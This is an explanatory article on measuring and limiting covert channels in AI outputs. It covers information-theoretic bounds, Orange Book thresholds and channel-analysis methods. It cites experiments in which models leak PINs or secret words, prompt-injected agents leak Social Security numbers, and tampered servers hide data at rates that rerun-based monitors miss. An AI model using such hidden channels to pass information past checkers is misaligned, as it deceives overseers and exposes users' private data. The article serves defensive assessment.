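# Measuring and limiting covert channel capacity in the outputs of AI systems

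## What a covert channel is and how an AI system's output can contain one

A covert channel is a path that carries information in violation of a system's rules. Computer scientists have studied them since the early 1970s, at first in operating systems that several users shared. The same problem arises with language models, which process confidential material and write text for other people to read.

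A company might give a language model a customer's file and ask it to write a letter. The file records whether the customer has a certain illness, which the letter must not disclose. The letter can open with "We will begin your application today" or "We will start your application today". The two sentences mean the same thing, and a reviewer would approve either. But if the model writes "begin" for customers who have the illness and "start" for everyone else, anyone who knows this convention can tell from the letter whether the customer has the illness, even though the letter never mentions health. The letter then carries one hidden bit, which is a choice between two possibilities.

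A covert channel involves a sender that hides information in the output, a receiver that reads it, and often a checker that may inspect or alter the output in between. The sender need not have a plan. Training could have left the model with a tendency to hide information, or an intruder could have tampered with the server that runs the model.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The general problem goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data and wants a guarantee that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. He pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a wrong answer, which gives the customer evidence for a complaint.

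Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude, such as the service writing the data to a file in its owner's directory or sending the owner a message. Others are harder to stop. The service can encode data in the amount it bills, because the owner must get a copy of the bill. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the pattern in the machine's performance.

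Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds:

- storage that the operating system maintains, which the service can write and an outside program can read;
- legitimate channels, meaning outputs that the service has to produce anyway, such as the bill;
- covert channels, which nobody intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the system.

For the last two, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer, not the service, determines everything that goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job, as with an ordinary purchase order. Masking can take a lot of resources to enforce. A customer willing to accept some leakage can use fewer by limiting the channel's capacity instead.

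A language model's answer is a legitimate channel in this scheme, but masking suits it badly because a customer who could determine the answer in advance would not need the model. The remaining approach is to restrict the answer's form and bound how much hidden information it can still carry. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), agents built on language models are harder to analyse than the systems Lampson had in mind, because the model is opaque and non-deterministic and its output is open-ended language and media.

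*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) objects to relying on capacity bounds alone. It replaces Lampson's service and owner with learnt, reasoning agents. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record rather than some arbitrary fragment. But two agents with enough common knowledge can each work out which fact would do the most harm without communicating about it, so the channel has to carry only the value of that fact, which in the limit takes a single bit. The bound on leaked bits still holds, but it no longer implies a bound on harm. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and applies most strongly to secrets like the diagnosis in the letter. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity reduction will often be enough where the harm depends on many bits of a record.

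### Storage channels and timing channels

Later usage changed Lampson's terms. The US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria for trusted computer systems, widely known as the Orange Book, include a chapter titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It defines a covert channel as any communication channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the security policy, and it recognises two types. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of system resources to change the response time that a second process observes.

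*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) gives examples of a storage channel and a timing channel. The storage channel relies on the fact that UNIX does not delete a directory that has files in it. A process with access to secrets can put a file into a certain directory or leave it empty, and a process without that access can try to delete the directory and check for an error. This sends one bit to the second process without it ever opening a secret file. In the timing channel, two processes share a processor. The sender runs at an agreed moment to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0, and the receiver detects whether it had to wait.

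Channels like these can exist even in a system that has been formally proved secure. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the standard mathematical model of who may read and write what, then learning from the kernel's designer that a process at a high security level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model covered only access to data and did not include the state of the disk quota.

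In an AI system, a storage channel signals through the content of the output, such as its words, the last digit of a number, or the order of a list, while a timing channel signals through when the output appears. Gligor concedes that in theory there is no fundamental distinction between the two, and Wray (1992) discusses channels with aspects of both. The length of a model's answer can signal in both ways, because a longer answer usually takes longer to finish. If a checker trims every answer to the same length but releases it at the moment the model stopped writing, an observer can still infer the original length from the release time.

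### Side channels, steganography and the prisoners' problem

A side channel leaks information without a sender encoding it. For example, a system might take slightly longover some confidential inputs than over others, and an observer who timed it could learn something about those inputs. The rate of such a leak depends on how the system happens to behave, but the sender in a covert channel can choose the encoding that suits the channel best. An analyst measuring a covert channel therefore has to assume the best possible encoding.

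Steganography means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a steganographic scheme as a pair of procedures. One maps a secret message, and optionally a key, to an innocuous-looking object, and the other recovers the message from that object. The paper's example is a picture whose least significant pixel values hold the message while its appearance stays the same. The "begin" and "start" letter is steganography because it looks innocent, and it is also a covert channel because it breaks a rule.

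Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories gave this subject its standard example in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may exchange messages only through the warden's agents, and the warden reads everything. The warden lets the messages through, hoping to forge or alter one. The prisoners accept these conditions, provided they can authenticate each other's messages, and look for a way to hide secret communication in messages the warden reads. In the terms above, the prisoners are the sender and receiver, and the warden is the checker.

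Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the subliminal channel to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which a host country passes on enciphered messages and needs assurance that they contain only the agreed content. The host can decipher each message to check. Suppose that two different ciphertexts decipher to the same correct message. The host finds the expected text in either case, but the receiver also notes which ciphertext arrived and so gains one extra bit. The bit lies in the choice between equivalent forms, so, as Simmons remarks, nothing is hidden in the message itself. A choice between "begin" and "start" can carry a bit in the same way, and a reviewer who reads only for meaning cannot find it. Such channels can also be large. Simmons found room for as many hidden bits as open ones in two digital signature schemes.

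Whether the letter counts as a covert channel depends on the definition. Millen reserves "covert channel" for communication between processes that have no permission to communicate, and uses "information hiding" when the parties may talk but a censor restricts the subject. The letter is information hiding in Millen's terms, but it is a covert storage channel under the Orange Book's broader definition because the text carries information in violation of a policy.

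### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Rinberg and colleagues divide each step in two. The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, sometimes after excluding unlikely tokens. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

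Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens, "begin" and "start", with scores of 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows the gap to 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

The random draw is pseudorandom, which means that a starting number, called the seed, and the token's position in the text determine it completely. In one common method, the software derives a number between 0 and 1 from the seed, adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order, and takes the first token at which the running total exceeds that number. In the example at temperature 1, the number 0.40 gives "begin" and 0.90 gives "start". Another common method derives a separate random value for each token from the seed, adds it to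 the logarithm of that token's probability, and takes the token with the highest sum. With either method, the same probabilities and seed give the same token at a given position.

In practice, identical runs can still produce different text. Hardware and software introduce small variations in floating-point arithmetic, which can slightly shift the probabilities and change which token is picked when the choice is close. The rest of the text may then diverge, because each token affects the ones after it. A checker who reruns a model and gets a different word therefore cannot conclude from that alone that somebody interfered.

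A secret can get into the text when the model scores the possible next tokens or when one of them is drawn. The model can shift the scores if it has the confidential file in its input and has come to score "begin" higher when the file records the illness. An intruder who controls the server can replace the draw and select tokens to suit a message. Rinberg and colleagues address the tampered server, and state that their scheme gives no protection when leaking is the model's intended behaviour. Recomputing the output with the correct seed exposes a rigged draw but not shifted scores, because the model produces the same scores again.

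### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* argues that a claim about a covert channel is a claim about its capacity and must include a number. The measures of capacity date from 1948, when Shannon founded information theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

**Entropy** is the average uncertainty of a random choice, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. One of Shannon's examples is a source that produces four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is

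½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Four equally likely letters have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The choice between "begin" and "start" has an entropy of 0.84 bits at temperature 1 and 0.53 bits at temperature 0.5.

Secrets also have entropy. If one customer in a hundred has the illness, the diagnosis has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Schroeder de Witt is concerned with the weakness this creates in leakage limits, since on average the whole diagnosis fits within even a seemingly strict allowance of 0.1 bits per letter.

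**Mutual information** is the number of bits that the received signal reveals about the sent one. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the secret X before seeing the output Y minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives an example of partial leakage. X and Y are each 0 or 1, they are never both 0, and the three remaining combinations are equally likely. Before seeing Y, an observer has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about X. If Y is 0, X must be 1 and no uncertainty remains. If Y is 1, which happens two times in three, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so one bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits, so Y reveals 0.25 bits about X.

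In another of Tulsiani's examples, X and Y are independent fair bits, and Z is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. Y alone gives no information about X, but Y and Z together determine X. Suppose X is the secret, Y is the choice of word, and Z is a key that the sender and receiver share. A checker without the key would find no statistical link between wording and diagnosis, however many letters they collected, while the receiver would get one bit from every letter. A measured mutual information of zero therefore rules out leakage only to receivers who know no more than the person measuring.

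**Capacity** is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Shannon defined it as the largest mutual information that any choice of source can achieve. In his example, a line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The rate is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the information received by 0.081 bits per symbol. If noise flips half the symbols, the rate is zero, even though half still arrive correct by chance.

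The same calculation applies to a defence that adds noise. If a rewriting program swaps "begin" and "start" at random one time in ten, each choice between the two words still carries 0.53 bits. Noise slows a sender down without closing the channel. Lampson made the same point about system load in 1973, writing that a suitable encoding will get the information through as long as the effect is not zero.

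No code works reliably above capacity, however. Venkataramanan (2015) proves in *Data Processing, Fano's Inequality, Channel Coding Converse* that a sender who attempts a rate R over n uses of a channel with capacity C fails with a probability of at least 1 − C/R − 1/(nR). If a sender tries to send one bit per word through that rewriter over 100 words, the message will contain an error at least 46% of the time. The result counts any error as a failure, so a receiver may still guess part of a failed message correctly.

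Older security documents often use "bandwidth" for these rates. Gligor calls this an abuse of terminology, because bandwidth is strictly a property of analogue signals and is measured in hertz.

### Two facts that limit any sender

An output that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits. This is because the mutual information between the secret and the output cannot exceed the output's entropy, which is greatest when all N values are equally likely and then equals log₂ N. A yes-or-no verdict therefore carries at most one bit, and a rating from one to five at most about 2.32 bits. The limit holds for every encoding and every key, so it does not depend on the sender's skill.

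The limit holds only if N counts everything the receiver can observe. If a yes-or-no verdict can also arrive in any of ten distinguishable seconds, there are twenty possible observations and the limit rises to 4.32 bits. The bits also add up over repeated outputs. In principle, 512 one-bit verdicts can leak a 512-bit encryption key, which is Millen's example of a small and very valuable secret.

If a secret X influences a text Y, and a program turns Y into Z without any further access to X, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. This is the data-processing inequality, written I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Tulsiani's proof has two steps. Y and Z together contain exactly as much information about X as Y alone, because Z depends on X only through Y, and Z alone cannot contain more than Y and Z together. The inequality also applies to the receiver, whose decoding program, however powerful,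 cannot extract information that the text does not contain.

The condition about access is easy to break. A program that rewrites letters for style meets it if the program sees only the letter. If the program also gets the customer's file to check facts, it has its own access to the secret and could put back a bit that an earlier stage had removed. The program may also use random numbers, but only if they are independent of everything else (Bun, 2019, *Introduction to Information Complexity*).

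Together, the two facts can give a firm limit on how much a long text reveals. Suppose a model with access to the file may only choose one of 16 standard letters, and a separate program that sees only the number of the chosen letter writes it out in 500 words. The model can pass on at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the program cannot add any, so the wording of the finished letter reveals at most 4 bits about the file.

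## Deciding what must stay secret and how much leakage is tolerable

The 4-bit limit on the standard letters may be far too loose or stricter than necessary, depending on what the file contains. Four bits are enough to leak the diagnosis and three more yes-or-no facts about the customer. If the file instead holds a 256-bit encryption key, an attacker who learns 4 bits still has to guess the other 252. A capacity figure therefore means little until an assessment names the secret, the sender and the receiver.

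### The secret and the receiver

A system's rules determine which flows count as leaks. Gligor notes that a path between two processes that is a covert channel when policy forbids them to communicate at all can be an authorised channel when policy lets messages pass from a lower security level to a higher one. The tolerable rate of leakage also depends on the receivers' clearances. Gligor suggests that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable in a system that handles only secret and top-secret material and cannot leak below the secret level. The same rate may be unacceptable if the system also serves people with lower clearances.

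How much a text reveals also depends on what the receiver knows. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 profiles of invented users and had it write routine texts for them. They tested whether a reader could infer 15 private facts from the texts, such as health conditions and financial events. A general-purpose language model, looking for anything stated or implied, identified 8.2% of the true facts and raised false alarms 2.4% of the time. A much smaller model the researchers had trained on Opus's own outputs identified 14% at the same false-alarm rate.

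The advantage can be much larger if the receiver has a copy of the model. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked it for lists of ten random even numbers. Their receiver puts each candidate PIN into the same instructions, computes the probability that the model would produce the observed lists, and picks the PIN that gives the highest probability. With about 20 lists per PIN, none containing the PIN or a near copy of it, this method found the exact PIN in 24 of 50 cases. Single lists were much harder to match to their PINs when the receiver scored them with a different model. Anyone assessing a model with public weights should therefore assume that the receiver has them.

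### Four possible senders

**The model itself** can leak a secret without any plan to do so, as Qwen3-8B did. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven large models a secret word and asked each for a short story that did not mention or hint at it. A second model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. For five of the seven models, it picked correctly 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The secret words never appeared in the stories, but they affected the setting and imagery. For example, a story with the secret word "lighthouse" had an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

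Firmer instructions do not reliably prevent leaks. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every association with the word, most wrote stories conspicuously far from it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the reader then picked the right story only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its answers would have been right 91% of the time. Fairoze and colleagues found that models also tend to avoid digits they have to protect, which reveals them. Their accuracy on each digit of Opus 4.6's secret was no better than chance under a one-line confidentiality instruction, but 64% under a long confidentiality policy. At best, they recovered an entire four-digit secret from Opus 82% of the time, although two of the eight models they tested never leaked above chance at that length. Stricter wording did help on Qwen3-8B. When Bhardwaj and colleagues added a warning about leakage audits, their accuracy in picking the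 right condition out of five fell from 79% to 44%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

**A compromised inference server** is a different kind of sender because the intruder knows about the leak and designs the encoding. The server holds the model's weights and every customer's prompts, so the secret may be unrelated to the conversation that carries it. The receiver can be an ordinary user who sends a question and reads the reply. Rinberg and colleagues assume that this user also controls the seed and the sampling settings.

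**An agent misled by hostile input** can leak a secret even when the model and server are honest, because the attacker supplies the encoding in a message that the agent reads. Fairoze and colleagues tested this on a personal assistant that held its user's nine-digit Social Security number. The assistant never gave the number when they asked for it directly. They then trained an attacking model to write messages that made a chosen feature of the assistant's reply depend on the number. The attack recovered all nine digits in about 74% of trials on Opus 4.6 and 41% on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The receiver is whoever planted the message, so the risk depends heavily on whom the agent can write to.

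**When a provider alters sampling**, the customer needs protection from the provider, rather than the reverse. In watermarking, for example, the provider biases the choice of tokens so that its detector can later recognise the text. Rinberg and colleagues note that a watermark usually encodes a single bit, present or absent, and that even the fastest robust schemes carry about one bit per block of text. A watermark breaks no rule if the customer has agreed to it. The same technique would create a covert channel if the provider secretly marked each text with the customer's identity and the customer then published it anonymously.

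Gligor leaves out channels that only trusted administrators could use, because they have easier ways to disclose the same information. This exclusion only partly applies to an AI provider. A provider that stores its customers' prompts can read them without a covert channel, but it might need one to get information past a customer's own checks to somebody else.

### What deterministic decoding stops

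Decoding, the step that turns the model's scores into tokens, is deterministic if the software always takes the top-scoring token or samples with a seed fixed in advance. Apart from small hardware discrepancies, each prompt then has only one correct output, so a dishonest sampler can't leak information by choosing among correct outputs.

However, the suspected sender must not choose the seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, 2026) describes a channel that can carry 32 bits in one interaction through the choice of seed, without changing the model.

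Deterministic decoding does not stop a model from leaking a secret in its prompt. Suppose the model scores "begin" at 1 and "start" at 0 for customers who have the illness, and the other way round for everyone else. At temperature 1, it writes the word that matches the diagnosis 73% of the time, and a letter can carry at most 0.16 bits about the diagnosis. At temperature zero, it writes the matching word every time, and the limit rises to 1 bit because the sampling noise is gone. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the extreme case of a deterministic one-line program that leaks its entire secret input by copying it to its output.

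Deterministic decoding guarantees the same output only for the same prompt, and a different secret makes a different prompt, so the output can still depend on the secret. Leakage disappeared in some experiments where outputs varied little, because the output was almost the same whatever the secret was. Bhardwaj and colleagues did no better than chance when they asked for integers from 1 to 10. Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes, and Opus 4.6 told one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. The number experiments don't test deterministic decoding, since both Bhardwaj and colleagues and Fairoze and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.

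Keeping the secret out of the model's input closes this path. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend separating credentials and sensitive records from any model whose varied output outsiders can see. If the model must see the secret, a checker can enforce a fixed rule for choosing among equally acceptable answers, provided the rule does not depend on the secret. Without such a rule, the hidden capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of acceptable answers, according to *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026).

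### The Orange Book thresholds

The best-known numerical limits come from the US Department of Defense. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's rate is "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device normally produced output.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Slow channels were often deeply embedded in a system's design, and removing them could be expensive or slow the system down for legitimate users.
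- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a significant leak and correct it.

A model that writes 50 tokens a second and hides one bit in each would leak 50 bits per second. That is fifty times the acceptable rate but below the "high" threshold of 100 bits per second, which two simultaneous conversations would reach. One bit per token is an assumption, and the real number depends on the text and the sender.

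These thresholds fit language models badly, because models write in bursts. A 650-token letter takes 13 seconds to write and could carry 650 hidden bits, enough for two 256-bit keys. If the model writes one such letter a day, its average rate is 0.0075 bits per second, well below even the audit threshold.

In a 1993 guide, Gligor objected that the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second were not based on any specific policy, and argued that each application needed its own threat analysis. One of the guide's examples is a system that processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, would take more than three minutes to leak one image, and in an hour would leak less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considers this threat negligible, partly because auditors would probably notice a channel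 that ran for that long.

The other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving it exposed for most of the session. Gligor proposes a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key expires before it has fully leaked. The tolerable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

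### Short messages and the limits of capacity

A rate can be misleading even when it is zero. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a noiseless channel that gets slower with use. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock to send, the second takes 2, the third 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

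n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick.

The rate is 1 bit per tick for a 1-bit message, 0.27 for 4 bits and less than 0.01 for 10. It approaches zero as messages get longer, and because capacity is a long-run rate, the channel's capacity is exactly zero. Yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message in 15 ticks without an error. Moskowitz and Kang also mention a zero-capacity channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. An AI agent that can leak a password in its first message of the day, and never again, would be similar.

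Moskowitz and Kang conclude that capacity is a suitable measure for very long files sent over a long time. For short secrets they add a "small message criterion", which states what a system will tolerate in terms of the message's length in bits, the time it takes to leak, and the fidelity with which it arrives. The PIN is 13.3 bits long, and an attacker has until the customer changes it. The fidelity the attacker needs depends on how many wrong guesses the bank allows. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the receiver ranked the right PIN first in 48% of cases and among its top five in 72%.

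In 2002 Moskowitz, LiWu Chang and Richard Newman extended the criticism to steganography in *Capacity is the Wrong Paradigm*. Steganography fails if the checker notices the hidden message, and capacity does not measure how noticeable the message is. They proposed assessing a method's "capability", which covers how much it can carry, how easily a checker can detect the message, and how well the message survives alteration.

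In recent tests on tampered servers, the attack that hid less data per token was harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested simulated attackers against a monitor that reran a model's outputs. On the small model Llama-3.2-3B, an attacker who did not know the seed hid 0.10 bits per token, and the monitor typically raised an alarm within six responses. An attacker who knew the seed and made only the least conspicuous changes hid 0.007 bits per token, and the monitor raised no alarm in 250 responses.

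Capability is a good guide to what a cautious sender would attempt, but it describes only known methods. A defender who has to allow for untried methods still needs an upper bound.

### The chance of guessing the secret

Mutual information has a related weakness. It is an average, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that averages suit channels used many times, whereas an attacker may see only one output. Smith illustrates the problem with two programs that process a random secret, here 64 bits long. The first outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the last 9 bits. By mutual information, the second program leaks slightly more, 9 bits against 8.2. But the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second leaves an attacker with one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing it.

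Smith therefore measures a leak by how much it improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before seeing any output, the best guess is the most probable value, and it succeeds with probability

V(X) = maxₓ P(x).

After seeing output y, the attacker chooses the value that is now most probable. The average chance of success becomes

V(X|Y) = Σᵧ maxₓ P(y|x) P(x).

The **min-entropy leakage** is log₂ of the ratio V(X|Y) / V(X). It is about 61 bits for the program that sometimes outputs the whole secret and 9 bits for the other, so it correctly ranks the first program as leaking more.

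A firm limit follows from the formula. P(y|x) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so no term in the sum can exceed V(X). An output of k bits has at most 2ᵏ possible values, so the sum has at most 2ᵏ terms. Therefore

V(X|Y) ≤ 2ᵏ V(X),

and k bits of output raise the chance of a correct guess at most 2ᵏ times. A blind guess at a random four-digit PIN succeeds once in 10,000 tries. After a 4-bit output it can succeed at most 16 times in 10,000. An attacker who learns 100 bits about a random 256-bit key still has at most one chance in 2¹⁵⁶.

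By the same measure, the number-list experiment leaked 12.2 of a possible 13.3 bits from about 20 lists, since the share of PINs found was 48% instead of 0.01%, a 4,800-fold improvement. In an earlier trial on 12 other PINs, Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered none exactly from up to three lists, so someone testing only a few outputs could have judged this system safe.

Min-entropy leakage understates the exposure of rare conditions. If one customer in a hundred has the illness, an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right 99% of the time. A letter that reveals the diagnosis with certainty raises this only to 100%, a leakage of 0.014 bits, even though it exposes every customer who is ill. Weighting the guesses by their value to the attacker corrects this. If correctly identifying an ill customer is worth 99 times as much as correctly identifying a healthy one, the letter doubles the attacker's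 expected gain, and the leakage is one full bit. The limit of 2ᵏ still holds with weighted guesses. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites a theorem that, whatever the weighting, the leakage cannot exceed the largest min-entropy leakage the channel allows for any distribution of secrets.

### Rate limits and lifetime totals

A rate limit only delays a leak, which is enough if the secret loses its value in the meantime, as Gligor's session keys do after eight hours. If the secret keeps its value, the limit has to apply to the total amount leaked across every output that could carry it.

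Total leakage is harder to work out than the leakage rate, because outputs that each leak one bit can add up to different totals. Smith compares two ways of attacking a password with yes-or-no questions. Asking "is it this one?" k times can distinguish only k + 1 cases, while asking "is it larger than this?" k times can distinguish 2ᵏ. An assessor who does not control the questions should assume that k one-bit outputs leak k bits in total.

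How much leakage is tolerable depends on the size of the secret. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the monitor never caught an attacker who hid 0.03 bits per token in the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger open model. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take more than 260 trillion tokens. But the model's untampered responses averaged roughly 280 tokens, and 250 responses of that length would carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that limiting leakage to such rates may slow bulk theft of weights enough but does not protect small secrets.

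A rate limit on leaked weights is meant to make stealing them take longer than the model stays commercially valuable. Rinberg and colleagues expect this to be the case for leaks that take months or years. The limit has to cover all servers together, because an intruder could take a different part of the weights from each.

A yes-or-no fact, such as the diagnosis, is at the other extreme. No cap on output size can protect it, because a choice between two outputs is enough to reveal it. If even one such fact must not leak, the reliable approach is to keep it from the model.

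The times below assume a single stream of 50 tokens a second with one hidden bit in each token.

| Secret | Size | Time to leak | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no fact | At most 1 bit | 0.02 seconds | Lifetime total, close to zero |
| 256-bit key | 256 bits | 5 seconds | Lifetime total over all outputs until someone replaces the key |
| Customer file of 10 kilobytes | 80,000 bits | 27 minutes | Lifetime total for the file, with a much lower one for its most sensitive facts |
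| Terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | About 5,000 years, or six months over 10,000 streams | Rate across all servers |

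## Listing every part of an output that a sender could vary

The leak times in the table above apply only if the sender hides bits solely in its choice of tokens. A sender might also vary when a reply appears, which website an agent visits, or whether it answers at all, and limiting one of these channels does not limit the others. An assessor therefore needs to list the channels before measuring any of them.

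Gligor represents a covert channel as a variable, the operations that can alter it, and the operations that can view it in a way that bypasses the security policy. Identifying the channels means finding every such combination, which also shows where in the system to add delays, noise or logging.

### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) introduced a table for listing what a sender could vary. A university lecture, *Detecting Covert Channels*, gives a small example for a file system, with operations as columns and file attributes as rows. An R means the operation reveals something about the attribute, and an M means it can modify the attribute. In the row for file size, reading a file has an R, while writing, creating and destroying one each have an M. File size is therefore a possible channel from any process that can perform one of those three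 operations to any process that can read the file.

Gligor sets out the method in five steps:

1. Analyse every operation that users can call.
2. Build the table and mark each entry R, M, both or neither.
3. Add indirect reads. If an operation reveals x, and the system sets x according to y, the operation also reveals y.
4. Examine each attribute that one party can alter and another can read without being entitled to the first party's information. Label it L if the two already have a legal channel, N if the receiver can learn nothing useful, S if the sender and receiver are the same, and P if it is a potential channel.
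5. For each P, look for a way to use the channel in practice.

The method works on plain English descriptions as well as formal specifications and source code, but it finds only what the description contains. Gligor compares two analyses of three internal variables in Xenix, a version of UNIX. The first, based on the reference manuals, missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. The second, an automated analysis of the source code, found them. Gligor therefore recommends analysing the source code too.

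Source code reveals less about a system built on a language model, because it shows where information can travel but not what the model will send. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe an email tool that comes with written instructions for the model. The instructions might tell the model to fill in a fixed template or to copy a password into the message, and the tool's code would be identical in both cases.

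Kemmerer presented the matrix as a method for both storage and timing channels, but according to the lecture it works only for storage channels. An analyst who wants the matrix to cover delays has to enter them as attributes.

### Noninterference analysis

Another approach starts from the secret instead of the attributes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define one group of users as noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. For two users X and Y, take any sequence of inputs w that ends with an input from Y. Delete all of X's inputs to get a shorter sequence, w/X. X does not interfere with Y if Y's last output is the same in both cases:

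Y(w) = Y(w/X) for every w.

The definition covers the whole history because a system could store X's input and release it much later. An AI agent with a memory could do this too, by reading a file today and letting it affect a letter it writes next week. Gligor explains a theorem that lets the analyst check the system's internal states instead of every history. The analyst groups together states that Y cannot tell apart through any current or later output, and then proves that X's inputs never move the system out of its current group.

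For a language model, the test is to change the diagnosis in the file, keep everything else the same, and compare what the receiver sees. Two letters can differ by chance because the model draws its tokens at random, so the comparison has to be between probability distributions. In simplified notation, the condition that Li and colleagues use is

d(P(output | c, s₀), P(output | c, s₁)) ≤ δ

for every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁ and every context c, meaning everything else the model receives. Here d is a distance between distributions, and δ is the largest difference the assessor will tolerate. The output includes the final answer and everything else that leaves the system, byte for byte, so the condition covers paraphrases and encodings without a separate rule for each. Any key that the receiver knows must stay fixed in the comparison.

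Li and colleagues use this condition as a standard for judging defences and do not claim that their own defence meets it. They note that a finite sample of outputs cannot establish whether a defence meets it. Suppose a model adds a telltale phrase to one in 10,000 letters about ill customers and to no other letters. An assessor who compares 100 letters of each kind has a 99% chance of never seeing the phrase.

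Noninterference also covers only the outputs in the analyst's model. If the model leaves out arrival times, a system can satisfy noninterference while leaking information through delays. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that they may not describe every way users get information, and they exclude inference from authorised information. For example, a letter might be allowed to name the customer's clinic, and a reader could infer the customer's illness if the clinic treats only one.

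Proofs are more practical for the ordinary code around a model than for the model itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves noninterference for a small programming language that represents this code. The proof assumes that all data sources are inside the program, and its guarantee weakens if a plan marks untrusted data as trusted, which is how two attacks succeeded.

### Potential and real channels

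A method that works from a static description lists potential channels, which are real only if a sender and receiver can use them on the running system. In one of Gligor's examples, the UNIX operations "read" and "write" share an internal function, and some information flows in that function occur only in write mode. An analysis of the function alone lists those flows as potential channels for both operations, but they are not real channels for "read" because it can never switch the function into write mode.

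Automated tools also raise false alarms about legal flows. According to Gligor, one analysis of a secure operating system left 68 flows that the analysts could not prove legal, but only 14 of them caused covert channels.

A model that writes a data record itself can hide information in the order of the fields. If the model supplies only the values, and ordinary code always writes them in the same order, this channel does not exist. An assessor should rule out a channel only for a reason like this, not because an attempt to use it failed.

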